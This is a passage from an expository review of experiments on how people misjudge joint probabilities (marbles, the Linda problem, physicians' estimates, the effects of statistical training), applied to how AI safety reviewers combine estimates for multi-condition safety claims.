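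Direct estimates gave a less clear result. People put the chance of at least one prize at roughly 61%, 63% and 69%, which was 19, 25 and 31 percentage points higher than others had put the chance of a red marble. These averages did not differ reliably from the correct value. The two authors advise against reading much into the absolute levels, and the instructions are another reason for caution. Many people in pilot tests had answered 100% or repeated the chance of success on one trial, so the instructions included a hint that both answers were wrong. The hint could have lowered the average for the button, where 100% may be especially tempting.

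In the last version of each task, participants had to divide 100% among no success, exactly one success, and two or more. This version is the most useful for safety because, if the red marble or the prize stands for a harmful answer, "no success in any trial" means "no failure in any trial". That is a conjunction, since the system must avoid harm on every trial. Subtracting the estimates of at least one success from 100% also gives the probability of no failure that they imply.

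| Task, with each success counted as a failure | Correct chance of no failure | Average answer | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 draws from a jar, converted from "at least one" | 37% | 62% | +25 |
| 20 draws from a jar, asked directly | 36% | 62% | +26 |
| 100 button presses, converted from "at least one" | 37% | about 37% | about 0 |
| 100 button presses, asked directly | 37% | 25% | −11 |

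People were much too confident that nothing would go wrong when the problem was framed with marbles, but about right or too pessimistic when it was framed with the button. So the direction of error depends on the framing, even when the mathematics is the same.

Yousif and Keil suggest that people think of the prizes as a limited stock that must come out sooner or later, and they call this mistake the reservoir fallacy. Putting a marble back reminds the player that every draw starts afresh, but pressing a button gives no such reminder. The answers fit this idea fairly well. People put the chance of exactly one prize in 100 presses at 47% when it was 37%, as if "1 in 100" meant one in every hundred. Yousif and Keil allow for other explanations, such as people feeling a different sense of control when they draw a marble than when they press a button.

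If an evaluator reads that an assistant gives a harmful answer once in 100 conversations, expecting the failure to appear within 100 conversations will make them too sceptical of a clean record, while judging each conversation separately might make them too confident that the assistant is safe. But these experiments were about repeated chances of a rare event. A claim that an assistant is safe in English, in Portuguese and with tools looks more like Bar-Hillel's run of probable successes, and Yousif and Keil did not test that case with buttons. Their results make it hard to defend correcting every judgment for overestimation, but they do not show that evaluators underestimate compound safety claims.

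### When every component is probable

Developers usually make a compound claim when they think each part is likely to hold. Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025), in *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, included one such case in two studies. They showed people a picture of a jar with 90 blue and 10 yellow balls and asked for the probability of each of four exact sequences of three draws, with the ball put back after each draw. The estimates below come from the statistical model they fitted to the second study, which had 119 students.

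| Sequence | Correct probability | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue, blue | 72.9% | 74% |
| Blue, blue, yellow | 8.1% | 54% |
| Blue, yellow, yellow | 0.9% | 20% |
| Yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.1% | 8% |

People estimated the probability of three blue balls almost exactly right but greatly overestimated the other sequences. Some may have ignored the instruction to consider the exact order, but two blue balls and one yellow in any order still have a probability of only 24.3%. The four estimates add up to 156%, although no two of these sequences can happen together.

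The three blue balls are the closest match to a safety claim with three well-supported conditions, and people did not show the usual overestimation there. But people in Bar-Hillel's experiment overvalued seven draws with the same 90% chance of success on each. Both results would make sense if people lower their estimates too little as the number of draws grows. Irvine's mock jurors did this when they gave about the same answer for four elements of a legal claim as for two. Someone who still answered 74% for seven draws would be 26 percentage points too high, so people who judge a short claim accurately may still overestimate a long one.

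Abel and colleagues were mainly interested in emotional dominance, the extent to which a person feels in control and influential. In their first study, with 162 people in spring 2020, those who felt more dominant gave lower estimates than others for three blue balls and higher ones for the unlikely sequences, so their estimates were closer together. This was only a correlation, so in the second study they had some students write about situations that made them feel powerful or angry, and others about situations that made them feel anxious or weak. Those who wrote about power or anger gave lower estimates for three blue balls and slightly higher ones for the two least likely sequences. They were also more likely to name blue, blue, yellow as the most probable sequence.

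The effect on the estimates was small and barely statistically significant. The writing task also changed how pleasant the students felt, so dominance may not have been the only cause. A reviewer's mood might shift a joint estimate by a few points, but changing a jar to a button shifted the average by far more.

### When nobody knows what is in the box

Abel and colleagues also asked their participants how likely they were to catch COVID-19 within periods ranging from three days to a year. People who felt more dominant at the time gave more similar answers for short and long periods, much as they had with the coloured balls. But the researchers could not tell whose answers were more accurate, because nobody knew any participant's true risk.

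Nilsson and colleagues could distinguish a mistake about one box from a mistake in combining two because they had chosen the contents of the boxes themselves. Safety evaluators can't make this distinction for an AI system because its true component probabilities are unknown.

Uncertainty about the components also changes the correct answer. Suppose a box is equally likely to contain only red marbles or 80% red marbles. The chance of drawing red once is 0.90, just as in Bar-Hillel's bag. But the chance of drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, is the average of 1 and 0.8⁷, or about 0.605. Each red draw makes it more likely that the box is all red, and so that the next draw will also be red. It would therefore be right to prefer this bet to an even chance, although the same choice was a mistake with the bag of known contents.

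An evaluator of an AI system is usually unsure about something that affects several conditions at once, such as how well the safety training worked. The habit that leads people to overestimate with marbles could then bring the evaluator's answer closer to the truth. That would be luck, though, because people in these experiments gave high answers even when the draws were independent and there was no shared uncertainty to justify them.

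Learning is also harder outside the laboratory. Forty marbles are enough to tell a box with 95% solid marbles from one with 50%, but 40 conversations are far too few to test whether an assistant meets the standard of fewer than one harmful answer in ten thousand conversations. If an assistant fails once in a thousand conversations, ten times that limit, a tester who reads 40 of them has a 96% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

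## How people combine the parts: competing explanations

In laboratory experiments, people estimated the chance of three blue balls in a row almost exactly but overestimated the chance of seven red marbles in a row. Psychologists disagree about how people reach such answers. This matters for safety because a correction that suits one way of reasoning can worsen the answer of an evaluator who reasons differently.

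### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she worried about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

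Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is representativeness, meaning that people judge how well a statement fits the picture they have in mind instead of working out how many possibilities it covers. Linda resembles a typical feminist and does not resemble a typical bank teller, so a feminist bank teller falls in between. When 88 other students ranked the statements by resemblance alone, 85% put them in that order. In the main study, which used a list of eight statements about Linda, the average ranks for probability and for resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers dropped the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

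The correct argument did not persuade most students either. When 58 students saw it next to the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing.

A detail can also make a statement seem more probable by supplying a cause. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some students how probable it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the next year. They asked others about an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The typical estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake with the flood. A developer might likewise claim that an assistant will be safe for children because a filter will catch every harmful answer. This claim cannot be more probable than the claim that the assistant will be safe for children, because it also requires the filter to work, but it may sound more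 probable.

### What the shorter statement means

Some researchers object that the students made no mistake. A speaker who mentions both "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" seems to be drawing a contrast, so a listener may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, judging "bank teller and feminist" more likely breaks no rule of probability. Similarly, if a safety report lists "safe in Portuguese" next to "safe in Portuguese and with tools", a reader could easily take the first entry to mean Portuguese without tools.

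Tversky and Kahneman tested this objection in several ways. They had 119 students rate each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, so that the students did not have to treat the statements as alternatives, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. They then changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, and the share who favored the feminist bank teller fell to 57%. When they asked students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller.

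A tennis problem allowed a more direct check. In October 1980, 93 people ranked how likely various outcomes were if Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, reached the 1981 final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Another 56 people marked which of these descriptions fitted each of several possible match scores. Nearly all marked losing the first set as fitting a match that Borg went on to win, so they did not read that description as excluding a win.

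Misreading does seem to raise the error rate. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2014) reviews later experiments that used bets or listed "bank teller and not feminist" as a third option. Between 10% and 50% of answers in these experiments broke the rule, compared with more than 80% in the original Linda problem. Misreading therefore explains a good part of the Linda result, but the real errors that remain need another explanation.

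### Averaging the parts

Representativeness does not easily explain the conjunction fallacy in cases where there is nothing to resemble. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991) that included questions about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets. When the component probabilities were similar, people committed the fallacy as often on these questions as on problems like Linda's. They committed it equally often when the two parts concerned different people, such as Linda being a feminist and a man named Bill playing jazz.

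Perhaps, then, people combine the component probabilities themselves but use the wrong arithmetic. On the configural weighted average account, which Nilsson, Juslin and others put forward in 2009, they take an average that leans towards the lower component:

judged joint probability = w × lower component + (1 − w) × higher component

The weight w is between 0.5 and 1. If the components are 0.95 and 0.70 and w is 0.8, the answer is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75. A weighted average of two different numbers lies between them, so the answer exceeds the lower component, which is a single conjunction fallacy. People do not always commit this fallacy, so the account includes random variation, which sometimes pushes an answer below the lower component. The account fits Irvine's mock jurors, who mostly averaged, and most of the consistent students in Nilsson and colleagues' marble experiment.

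People respond to how the components are related, which an average with fixed weights ignores. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was instead whether Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55, the component probabilities were the same, but only 29% made the error. They concluded that averaging cannot be the general explanation, though they thought it might explain some errors, especially when people receive the component probabilities as numbers.

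### Counting with mistakes

Costello and Watts propose that a person estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit. In their account, called probability theory plus noise, errors arise because the person misreads each case with some small probability d, not because they use the wrong arithmetic. The later paper extends the account to imagined cases, which an evaluator of a new AI system would need.

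Suppose a person recalls 100 cases, of which 90 were safe, and misreads one in ten. They correctly count 81 of the 90 safe cases and mistakenly count one of the ten unsafe ones, which gives 82 instead of 90. In general, if P is the true probability, the average estimate is:

(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

The misreadings are random, but on average they pull estimates towards 0.5. The same formula applies to a joint probability because the person estimates it by counting cases in which both things happened, not by multiplying. A conjunction fallacy occurs when random error lifts the joint estimate above the estimate for a component. This is most common when the true joint and component probabilities are close, which also explains why linking age to heart attacks produced more fallacies.

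In this version, someone's joint estimate can exceed their estimate for a component at most half the time, yet 85% of students got the Linda problem wrong. Costello and Watts therefore added extra noise for conjunctions, reasoning that checking a case for two features allows more errors than checking it for one. The extra noise can push the average joint estimate above the average estimate for a component, but only if the true joint probability is below 0.5. For a safety claim that is probably true, it lowers the average joint estimate.

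The Bayesian sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020, leads to similar averages without any misreading. A person imagines a small number of cases, N, and counts the number S that fit. Because a small sample can mislead, they move the result towards one half, as a careful statistician might:

estimate = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

The number b sets the strength of this caution. With eight cases and b equal to 1, someone who imagines eight safe outcomes answers 0.90 rather than 1. The average estimate is (N × P + b) / (N + 2b), which is the same as the noise formula if d equals b / (N + 2b), or 0.1 in this example, so researchers cannot tell the two accounts apart from averages alone. The accounts differ in the range of possible answers. Here, the cautious sampler always answers between 0.10 and 0.90, while a person who miscounts could occasionally answer outside that range. If people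 imagine fewer cases for a conjunction because it is harder to picture, caution affects their estimates more, much as extra noise would.

### One judge, too high and too low

Suppose an assistant has a 0.95 probability of being safe in English and a 0.90 probability of being safe in Portuguese, and the two are independent. The probability that it is safe in both is 0.855. One evaluator knows the probability for each language but combines them by taking a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on the lower one. Another evaluator counts cases with an error rate of 0.1, so the estimates for each language are wrong as well as the joint estimate.

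| | Components as stated | Joint estimate | Compared with the correct 0.855 | Compared with the product of the stated components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who averages | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.055 too high | 0.055 too high |
| Evaluator who miscounts | 0.86 and 0.82 | 0.784 | 0.071 too low | 0.079 too high |

The evaluator who miscounts answers 0.784. By coherence, this is too high, since someone who states 0.86 and 0.82 and accepts independence should answer 0.705. By correspondence, it is too low. A researcher who had only the stated numbers would call both evaluators overconfident and the second slightly worse. But if the rule is to approve any system with a joint probability of at least 0.90, the evaluator who averages wrongly approves this system and the one who miscounts rejects it.

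Replacing the joint estimate with the product of the stated components corrects the error of the evaluator who averages, giving exactly 0.855. For the evaluator who miscounts, it gives 0.705 and doubles the error, because both component estimates are already too low. A reviewing body would need some record of how accurate its evaluators' component estimates have been before it could choose between the joint estimate and the product.

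These figures are averages, and the individual answers of the evaluator who miscounts would vary. If this evaluator draws on 100 cases for each estimate, the joint estimate will exceed the estimate for Portuguese about one time in six. Someone who is usually too pessimistic would therefore still sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy.

### What separates averaging from noise

Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equal zero. Costello and Watts argued that noise biases each of people's estimates but that the four biases cancel, so this combination of estimates should also average zero. They asked 83 people about pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold". The joint estimate broke the conjunction rule in 49% of cases, yet the combination averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. In their view, people who relied on rules of thumb would have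 no way to make their biases cancel.

But averaging can also predict zero. If people put weight w on the lower component for "and" and the same weight on the higher component for "or", the two answers always add up to the sum of the components. Costello and Watts acknowledge this in their later paper. Their second experiment, with 66 students, also gave a less clear result. The combination averaged −3.9 points, more than three standard errors from zero if every answer is treated as independent. The average was near zero only after they pooled this combination with a different one that averaged +3.8.

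The accounts differ more sharply in what they predict about inconsistent people. If noise causes the fallacy, people with noisier judgements should commit it more often, but if people average and noise sometimes prevents the fallacy, they should commit it less often. Costello and Watts found a correlation of 0.57 between noise and fallacies in their second experiment, which favours their noise account. However, they inferred each student's noise from sums such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A), which should be zero for someone who makes no errors. Overestimating joint probabilities makes this sum large, whether the cause is noise or averaging, so the correlation is weak evidence for either account.

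Asking the same question twice is a cleaner way to measure noise. Nilsson and colleagues did this in their marble experiment and found almost no correlation between how inconsistent a student's answers were and how many conjunction errors the student made. That result fits neither account well, although with fewer than 30 students they could have missed a moderate correlation in either direction.

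If noise causes fallacies, averaging a person's two answers should remove some of them. An experiment by Nilsson, Winman, Juslin and Hansson in 2009 instead found more fallacies in the averaged answers than in the single ones. Costello and Watts reply that people round their answers, which produces ties between a component and the conjunction. A tie does not count as a fallacy, and averaging breaks many ties. In a simulation with answers rounded to the nearest 10%, their model produced fallacies in 16% of single answers and 19% of averaged ones.

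The most detailed comparison uses data that Fisk and Pidgeon published in 1996. Their participants read ten scenarios, including Linda's, and judged 29 pairs of events. Costello and Watts fitted the extra-noise version of their model to the results.

| Type of pair | Single fallacies, people | Single fallacies, noise model | Double fallacies, people | Double fallacies, noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
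| Both events likely | 36.5% | 32.3% | 19.3% | 3.1% |
| One likely, one unlikely | 61.2% | 57.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Both unlikely | 29.7% | 30.5% | 4.9% | 1.7% |

The model's close match to the single fallacies is less impressive than it looks, because Costello and Watts did not know the joint probabilities that participants had in mind. For each pair, they chose the value that best reproduced the number of fallacies. They note that probability theory allows only a narrow range of values, and they claim only that the model can match the data, not that it predicted them.

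The noise model does worse at predicting the size of the estimates. With the chosen amount of extra noise, the average joint estimate can exceed the average estimate for the less likely component by at most 0.015. For the ten pairs of one likely and one unlikely event, the difference was 0.096 on average and 0.21 in one scenario. A weighted average with 0.8 on the lower component comes within about 0.03 of people's joint estimates for these pairs. But averaging fails when both events are unlikely. In seven of those nine pairs, the average joint estimate was lower than the average estimate for either component, which is impossible for a weighted average of the two.

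All the competing explanations have trouble with double fallacies, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than either one alone. An average can never exceed both components, and the noise model produced double fallacies in only 1.5% of its simulated answers, compared with 9.1% of real ones. People made them most often when both events were likely, as they usually are in a safety claim. Random variation around an average could explain some of these, since two likely events often have similar probabilities and a small upward error would then put the estimate above both.

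A result from Tversky and Kahneman is harder to explain. They told 96 students about a runner named Peter, whose best time for the mile was 4:06, and asked them to rank several outcomes of his next race by probability. Of the students, 48% ranked a fast second half together with a finish in under four minutes above each of those outcomes on its own. Even if the two outcomes seemed equally probable and all three judgements were equally noisy, the combination would rank highest of the three by chance only a third of the time. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that a fast second half makes the four-minute mile easy to believe, and that this belief affects how probable the two seem together.

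### Intuition and calculation

No single formula covers all this, and people may not use a single method. *Naive Probability* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2014) proposes that people think about uncertain events by building mental models, small simulations of what might happen. On this account, people who judge intuitively turn these models into a rough sense of likelihood, with about eight steps between impossible and certain, and split the difference when two components conflict. People who deliberate can work with numbers and may multiply them. For the assistant in the example above, intuition would give about 0.925 and multiplication 0.855.

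They tested this on 42 people, who estimated the probability of each of two real future events, in areas such as politics, sport and science, and the probability of both happening. In half of the trials the three estimates were incoherent, with the joint estimate either higher than a component estimate or below the minimum that the components allow. People multiplied the component probabilities in 25% of trials when they gave the joint estimate first, and in 42% when they gave it last, with both component estimates fresh in mind.

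That gives some support to the idea that explicit numbers encourage calculation. Irvine's results are a reason for doubt, since most of the mock jurors who gave a number for each element still averaged the numbers. Khemlani and colleagues also scored answers generously, counting one as a product or an average if it was within 12.5 percentage points of the exact figure. For components of 0.95 and 0.90, the product and the average are only 7 points apart, so this method could not tell which one a safety evaluator had used.

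### More than two conditions

The experiments comparing averaging, noise and mental models all used pairs, but the accounts have very different implications for longer claims. If conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, someone who averages answers 0.95 however many there are. Someone who counts with an error rate of 0.1 answers, on average, about 0.72 for five conditions, when the correct figure is 0.77, and 0.39 for twenty, when it is 0.36. These answers are too low for up to thirteen conditions and too high from fourteen on, because the correct probability falls below 0.5 at fourteen. The Bayesian sampler gives the same averages if people always imagine eight cases. If noise grows with each condition, or people imagine fewer cases, the answers for long claims move closer to 0.5.

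The representativeness account does not predict a specific probability. Each new condition could raise or lower the judged probability depending on how well it fits the story, so a long list of safeguards that fit together might be more convincing than a short one. On the mental-model account, the judgment depends on whether the evaluator stops to calculate. Intuitive reasoning can repeat an operation only a few times, so it is unclear how an evaluator relying on intuition would judge twenty conditions.

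Some of the experiments with marbles and balls went beyond two events. Nobody designed them to compare these accounts, but they allow a rough check:

| Task | Correct | Any average | Noise model, error rate 0.1 | People's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three blue balls, 0.90 each | 0.729 | 0.90 | 0.683 | 0.74 |
| Seven red marbles, 0.90 each | 0.478 | 0.90 | 0.483 | Most preferred it to a 0.50 bet |
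| Twenty draws without the red marble, 0.95 each | 0.358 | 0.95 | 0.387 | 0.62 |

Averaging predicts the right direction of error for the longer runs but greatly exaggerates its size, and it is wrong about the three blue balls. The noise model comes fairly close for the blue balls but fails on the longer runs. Adding more noise wouldn't help, because noise can only move an estimate towards 0.5, not past it, so it cannot make most people prefer seven reds or raise the average answer for twenty draws to 0.62. People who know the exact odds may not be counting cases at all, in which case the noise model isn't meant to explain these tasks. Evaluators who work from test results for each condition are in much the same position.

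The button experiment is evidence against both formulas. The chance of getting through 100 trials without the event was the same for the jar and the button, but people were far too confident with the jar and about right or too pessimistic with the button. Both formulas use only the component probabilities and the number of trials, so each must give the same answer for the jar and the button. Neither is therefore a sound basis for using judgements about two conditions to predict how wrong an evaluator will be about twenty.

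## Whether expertise improves these judgements

Most people in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers, whereas the people who judge safety claims are usually professionals. They may be experts in the subject, which for an AI system includes knowing how it tends to fail and how much its test results prove. They may also be experts in probability, which includes knowing how to combine estimates and recognising when a question requires it. Many people have only one of these kinds of expertise.

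Knowledge of the subject should improve evaluators' estimates of how likely a system is to be safe under each condition, and of how safety under one condition relates to safety under another. An engineer who knows that a single filter protects an assistant in both English and Portuguese will expect safety in one language to go with safety in the other. But the engineer could still judge the assistant more likely to be safe in both languages than in one of them. Knowledge of probability should prevent that mistake, though it doesn't help estimate how likely the filter is to fail.

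### Doctors and forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman gave medical problems to 103 internists, of whom 37 were taking a postgraduate course at Harvard and 66 could admit patients to the New England Medical Center. One problem described a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung. The doctors ranked six symptoms or pairs of symptoms by how likely she was to have them. One item was partial paralysis, which is very unusual with such a clot. Another was partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom.

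A pair of symptoms that includes paralysis cannot be more probable than the paralysis alone, but most of the doctors ranked the pair higher. Across five such problems, the share who did so ranged from 73% to 100% and averaged 91%. Misreading does not seem to explain this, because 60 of the 62 doctors asked said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one. In a separate discussion with 24 physicians who had made the same mistake, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and they did not defend their answers.

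Medical knowledge may even have contributed to the error. Another 32 physicians ranked the same symptoms by how typical they were of the patient's condition, and their ranking almost matched the ranking by probability. Only someone who knows that a clot in the lung causes breathlessness would find that breathlessness and paralysis together fit the patient better than paralysis alone. The results show that clinical knowledge does not prevent the error. Because no lay people answered these questions, they do not show whether doctors make it more or less often than other people would.

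Professional forecasters deal with probability more directly. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both the same suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, more than three times as high, even though the second scenario also required an invasion.

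A question about oil gave a smaller difference. The typical probability estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was weaker because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the study can't show how often individuals committed the fallacy. Similarly, a safety reviewer often sees only the version of a claim that the developer submitted, with no shorter version to show that the added details can only make it less probable.

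### Two steps that must both succeed

When doctors rank symptoms, they may be judging how well the symptoms fit a disease rather than how probable they are. This is less likely when they judge a plan that works only if every step succeeds, which has the same form as a compound safety claim. In *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) tested doctors on two-step plans. They became interested in the problem because of a real case in which a patient received misguided advice about probabilities and her child later died of injuries from a prolonged labour.

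In one survey, 67 obstetricians read about a baby in brow presentation, where the brow comes first and the baby has to turn before a normal delivery. They estimated the probability of a successful vaginal delivery, then the probability that the baby would turn into a deliverable position and the probability of a vaginal delivery from that position.

In another survey, 84 pulmonologists read about a nodule found by chance in a patient's lung. They first estimated the probability that a biopsy would reveal cancer, then the probability that the nodule was cancerous and the probability that the biopsy would detect the cancer if it was there. Nobody in either survey could change an earlier answer.

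| | Obstetricians | Pulmonologists |
|---|---|---|
| Single conjunction fallacy | 68.7% | 64.3% |
| Double conjunction fallacy | 6.0% | 22.6% |
| Either fallacy | 74.6% | 86.9% |
| Average excess of the joint estimate over the product of the doctor's own components | 12.8 percentage points | 19.8 percentage points |

Dependence between the steps doesn't justify these answers. The calculation by Arkes and colleagues doesn't require the steps to be independent, although they describe them that way. The probability that a biopsy detects cancer is conditional on the patient having cancer, so multiplying it by the probability of cancer gives the probability that the patient has cancer and the biopsy detects it.

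The obstetricians' high estimates are easier to justify than the pulmonologists'. Their survey named one position from which the baby could be delivered, but a baby in brow presentation can sometimes turn into others that also allow delivery. An obstetrician who considered these could reasonably give a higher probability of delivery than the product. The biopsy has no comparable alternative, apart from the small chance of a false positive, yet the pulmonologists' estimates exceeded the product by more.

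The percentages of fallacies also depend on an unusual scoring rule. Arkes and colleagues counted a joint estimate equal to one of its components as a single fallacy, unless the doctor had called the other component certain. Most researchers do not count such ties, which obey the conjunction rule. But in these two surveys, a tie is incoherent. A doctor who thinks a nodule is 60% likely to be cancerous and the biopsy 90% likely to detect the cancer should put the chance of finding cancer at 54%, not 60%. The scoring rule is therefore defensible, but it makes the rates of 74.6% and 86.9% hard to compare with those from other studies. The average excess over the product is more useful because it does not depend on whether ties count as fallacies.

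That excess measures incoherence rather than error, since nobody knew the true probabilities. The doctors' joint estimates ranged from 1% to 93% for the delivery and from 20% to 100% for the biopsy. Because all the doctors in a survey had read the same case, Arkes and colleagues infer that many of these estimates were wrong. That inference is fair, but the spread doesn't show that the joint estimates were too high on average. If a pulmonologist rates both components too low, a joint estimate above the product of those ratings may be correct.

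Even so, a doctor whose probability estimates are incoherent can reach opposite decisions from the same opinions. Suppose a hospital advises an immediate caesarean when the probability of a successful vaginal delivery is below 40%. An obstetrician estimates the two component probabilities at 60% and 55%, which multiply to 33%, so the hospital would advise the operation. If the same obstetrician's direct estimate of the joint probability is 12.8 points higher, at about 46%, the hospital would advise waiting. A rule that approves AI systems when their estimated probability of being safe is above a fixed threshold would have the same weakness.

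Long experience did not seem to help. The correlation between years since the medical degree and the size of the excess was 0.239 among obstetricians (P = .05) and 0.074 among pulmonologists (P = .51). Neither was statistically significant, but both were positive, so doctors with longer careers tended to exceed the product slightly more. The implied 95% confidence intervals run from about 0 to 0.45 and from about −0.15 to 0.29, so a large benefit from experience is unlikely. But the doctors had held their degrees for 28 years on average and the surveys included no students, so the results can't show whether the first few years of practice make a difference.

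The surveys typically took two or three minutes, and doctors might take more care with a real patient. The excess also can't be as large for a claim with two well-supported conditions. Two probabilities of 0.95 multiply to 0.9025, so even an evaluator who was certain of the whole claim would exceed the product by less than ten percentage points.

### When the pair seems likelier than either part

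Another study of physicians, *Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians' Probability Judgment* (Crupi, Elia and colleagues, 2018), found double fallacies much more often. It asked about diagnosis and prognosis instead of the steps of a procedure. According to Arkes and colleagues, 62% of the physicians in one of its surveys and 49% in the other judged two possibilities together to be more probable than either one alone.

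Crupi and colleagues think that physicians judge how strongly the evidence supports a statement rather than how probable the statement is. Suppose a disease raises the probability of each of two symptoms from 10% to 40%, and the symptoms are independent both in people with the disease and in people without it. The disease then raises the probability of having both from 1% to 16%. The pair is still less probable than either symptom, but its probability has risen sixteenfold and each symptom's only fourfold. A doctor who judges by strength of support could therefore rank the pair above either symptom.

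A safety evaluator could make the same substitution. A report of excellent safety training may, in this sense, support the claim that an assistant is safe in two languages more strongly than it supports the claim about either language. Whether evaluators do this is unknown, but the explanation would apply best to evaluators who understand the evidence well, because they can tell what it supports.

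Arkes and colleagues cite the high rates of double fallacies as evidence against averaging. The obstetricians in their own study are weaker evidence, because random variation around an average could account for four double fallacies among 67 doctors. The rate among physicians ranges from 6% to 62% depending on the question, so no single figure can be applied to safety evaluators.

The medical evidence also rests on few problems. Crupi and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of the conjunction fallacy and found only one medical problem besides those of Tversky and Kahneman. On that problem, about half of the early medical students tested thought a patient with a cold was more likely to have a runny nose and diarrhoea than to have diarrhoea. This rate is lower than the 91% for experienced internists, but the questions were different, so the comparison doesn't show that doctors get worse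 with training.

### Training in statistics

Training in statistics made little difference when Tversky and Kahneman tested people on the Linda problem. Participants ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, and 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics put "bank teller and active feminist" above "bank teller". So did 90% of graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 85% of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced ones. The doctoral group had only 32 members, but they knew the conjunction rule better than almost any safety reviewer is likely to.

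Statistical training made more difference when the question made it easier to see that one statement included the other. On the nine-point rating scale, only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the feminist bank teller higher than the bank teller, compared with 82% of undergraduates. In interviews, people with and without training had generally noticed that one statement included the other, but the trained students understood that this determined the answer, while the untrained students treated it as one consideration among several.

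These results suggest that statistical training helps when a person sees that a rule applies, but does not reliably make them look for one. The graduate students may have differed from the undergraduates in ways other than training, but the comparison is still the clearest case here of trained people doing better.

Ordinary medical statistics courses seem to offer less protection. Msaouel, Kappos and colleagues surveyed 153 doctors in specialist training at eight Athens hospitals for *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents* (2014). The doctors read about John, an obese 42-year-old with chest pain whose father and brother had coronary artery disease, and then ranked six statements about his health by likelihood. His history strongly suggests coronary artery disease and gives no sign of Huntington's disease, a rare inherited brain disorder. Yet 68.6%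 of the doctors ranked the two diseases together above Huntington's disease alone.

This error was not significantly related to the doctors' past courses in statistics, their scores on a seven-question statistics test, or their year of specialist training. The test scores were related to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance will soon correct an unusual run. The doctors read that about one in ten patients who cough up blood at a clinic have tuberculosis, and that the last nine had all tested negative. Those with higher test scores were more likely to see that the tenth patient's chance of having tuberculosis was still about 10%.

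The survey is a weak test of statistical expertise because the doctors scored an average of 2.1 out of seven, and only two answered every question correctly. In a pilot with seven other residents, the two with advanced statistical training got every question right, while four of the other five committed the conjunction fallacy. That pattern fits the results for graduate students, but two people are too few to show much.

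The American physicians had been dismayed by their mistake, but the four residents who got it wrong were reluctant to accept the mathematical answer even after a long discussion. They insisted that it made more sense to attend to John's many risk factors for heart disease. Msaouel and colleagues suggest that doctors rank possible diagnoses partly by how harmful it would be to miss them. If so, some of the doctors were answering a practical question about what to investigate. An evaluator who moves a threat up a list because it would be catastrophic is doing something similar, so that list is not a ranking of probabilities.

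Numeracy, the ability to understand and work with numbers, gives a small advantage. In *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) asked 213 adults from Uppsala, Sweden, to judge 100 geographical statements, such as that France has a larger area than Costa Rica, and to say how confident they were in each judgement. The participants also judged 50 pairs made from the same statements, after the researchers had explained that a pair is true only if both parts are.

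On average, people committed the conjunction fallacy on 50% of the pairs. More numerate people did so less often, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and performance on a reasoning test. But the correlation was only −0.21, so numeracy accounted for about 4% of the variation in error rates, and even the most numerate quarter made the error often. Of two earlier studies that Winman and colleagues mention, one found fewer errors among numerate people and the other found no significant relationship.

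Numeracy helped more with single statements. The more numerate half of the participants showed almost no overconfidence, as their average confidence matched the share of statements they got right, while the less numerate half were too confident. An evaluator with an excellent record on individual conditions may therefore still be unreliable when judging them together, so that record is not enough to certify their joint estimates.

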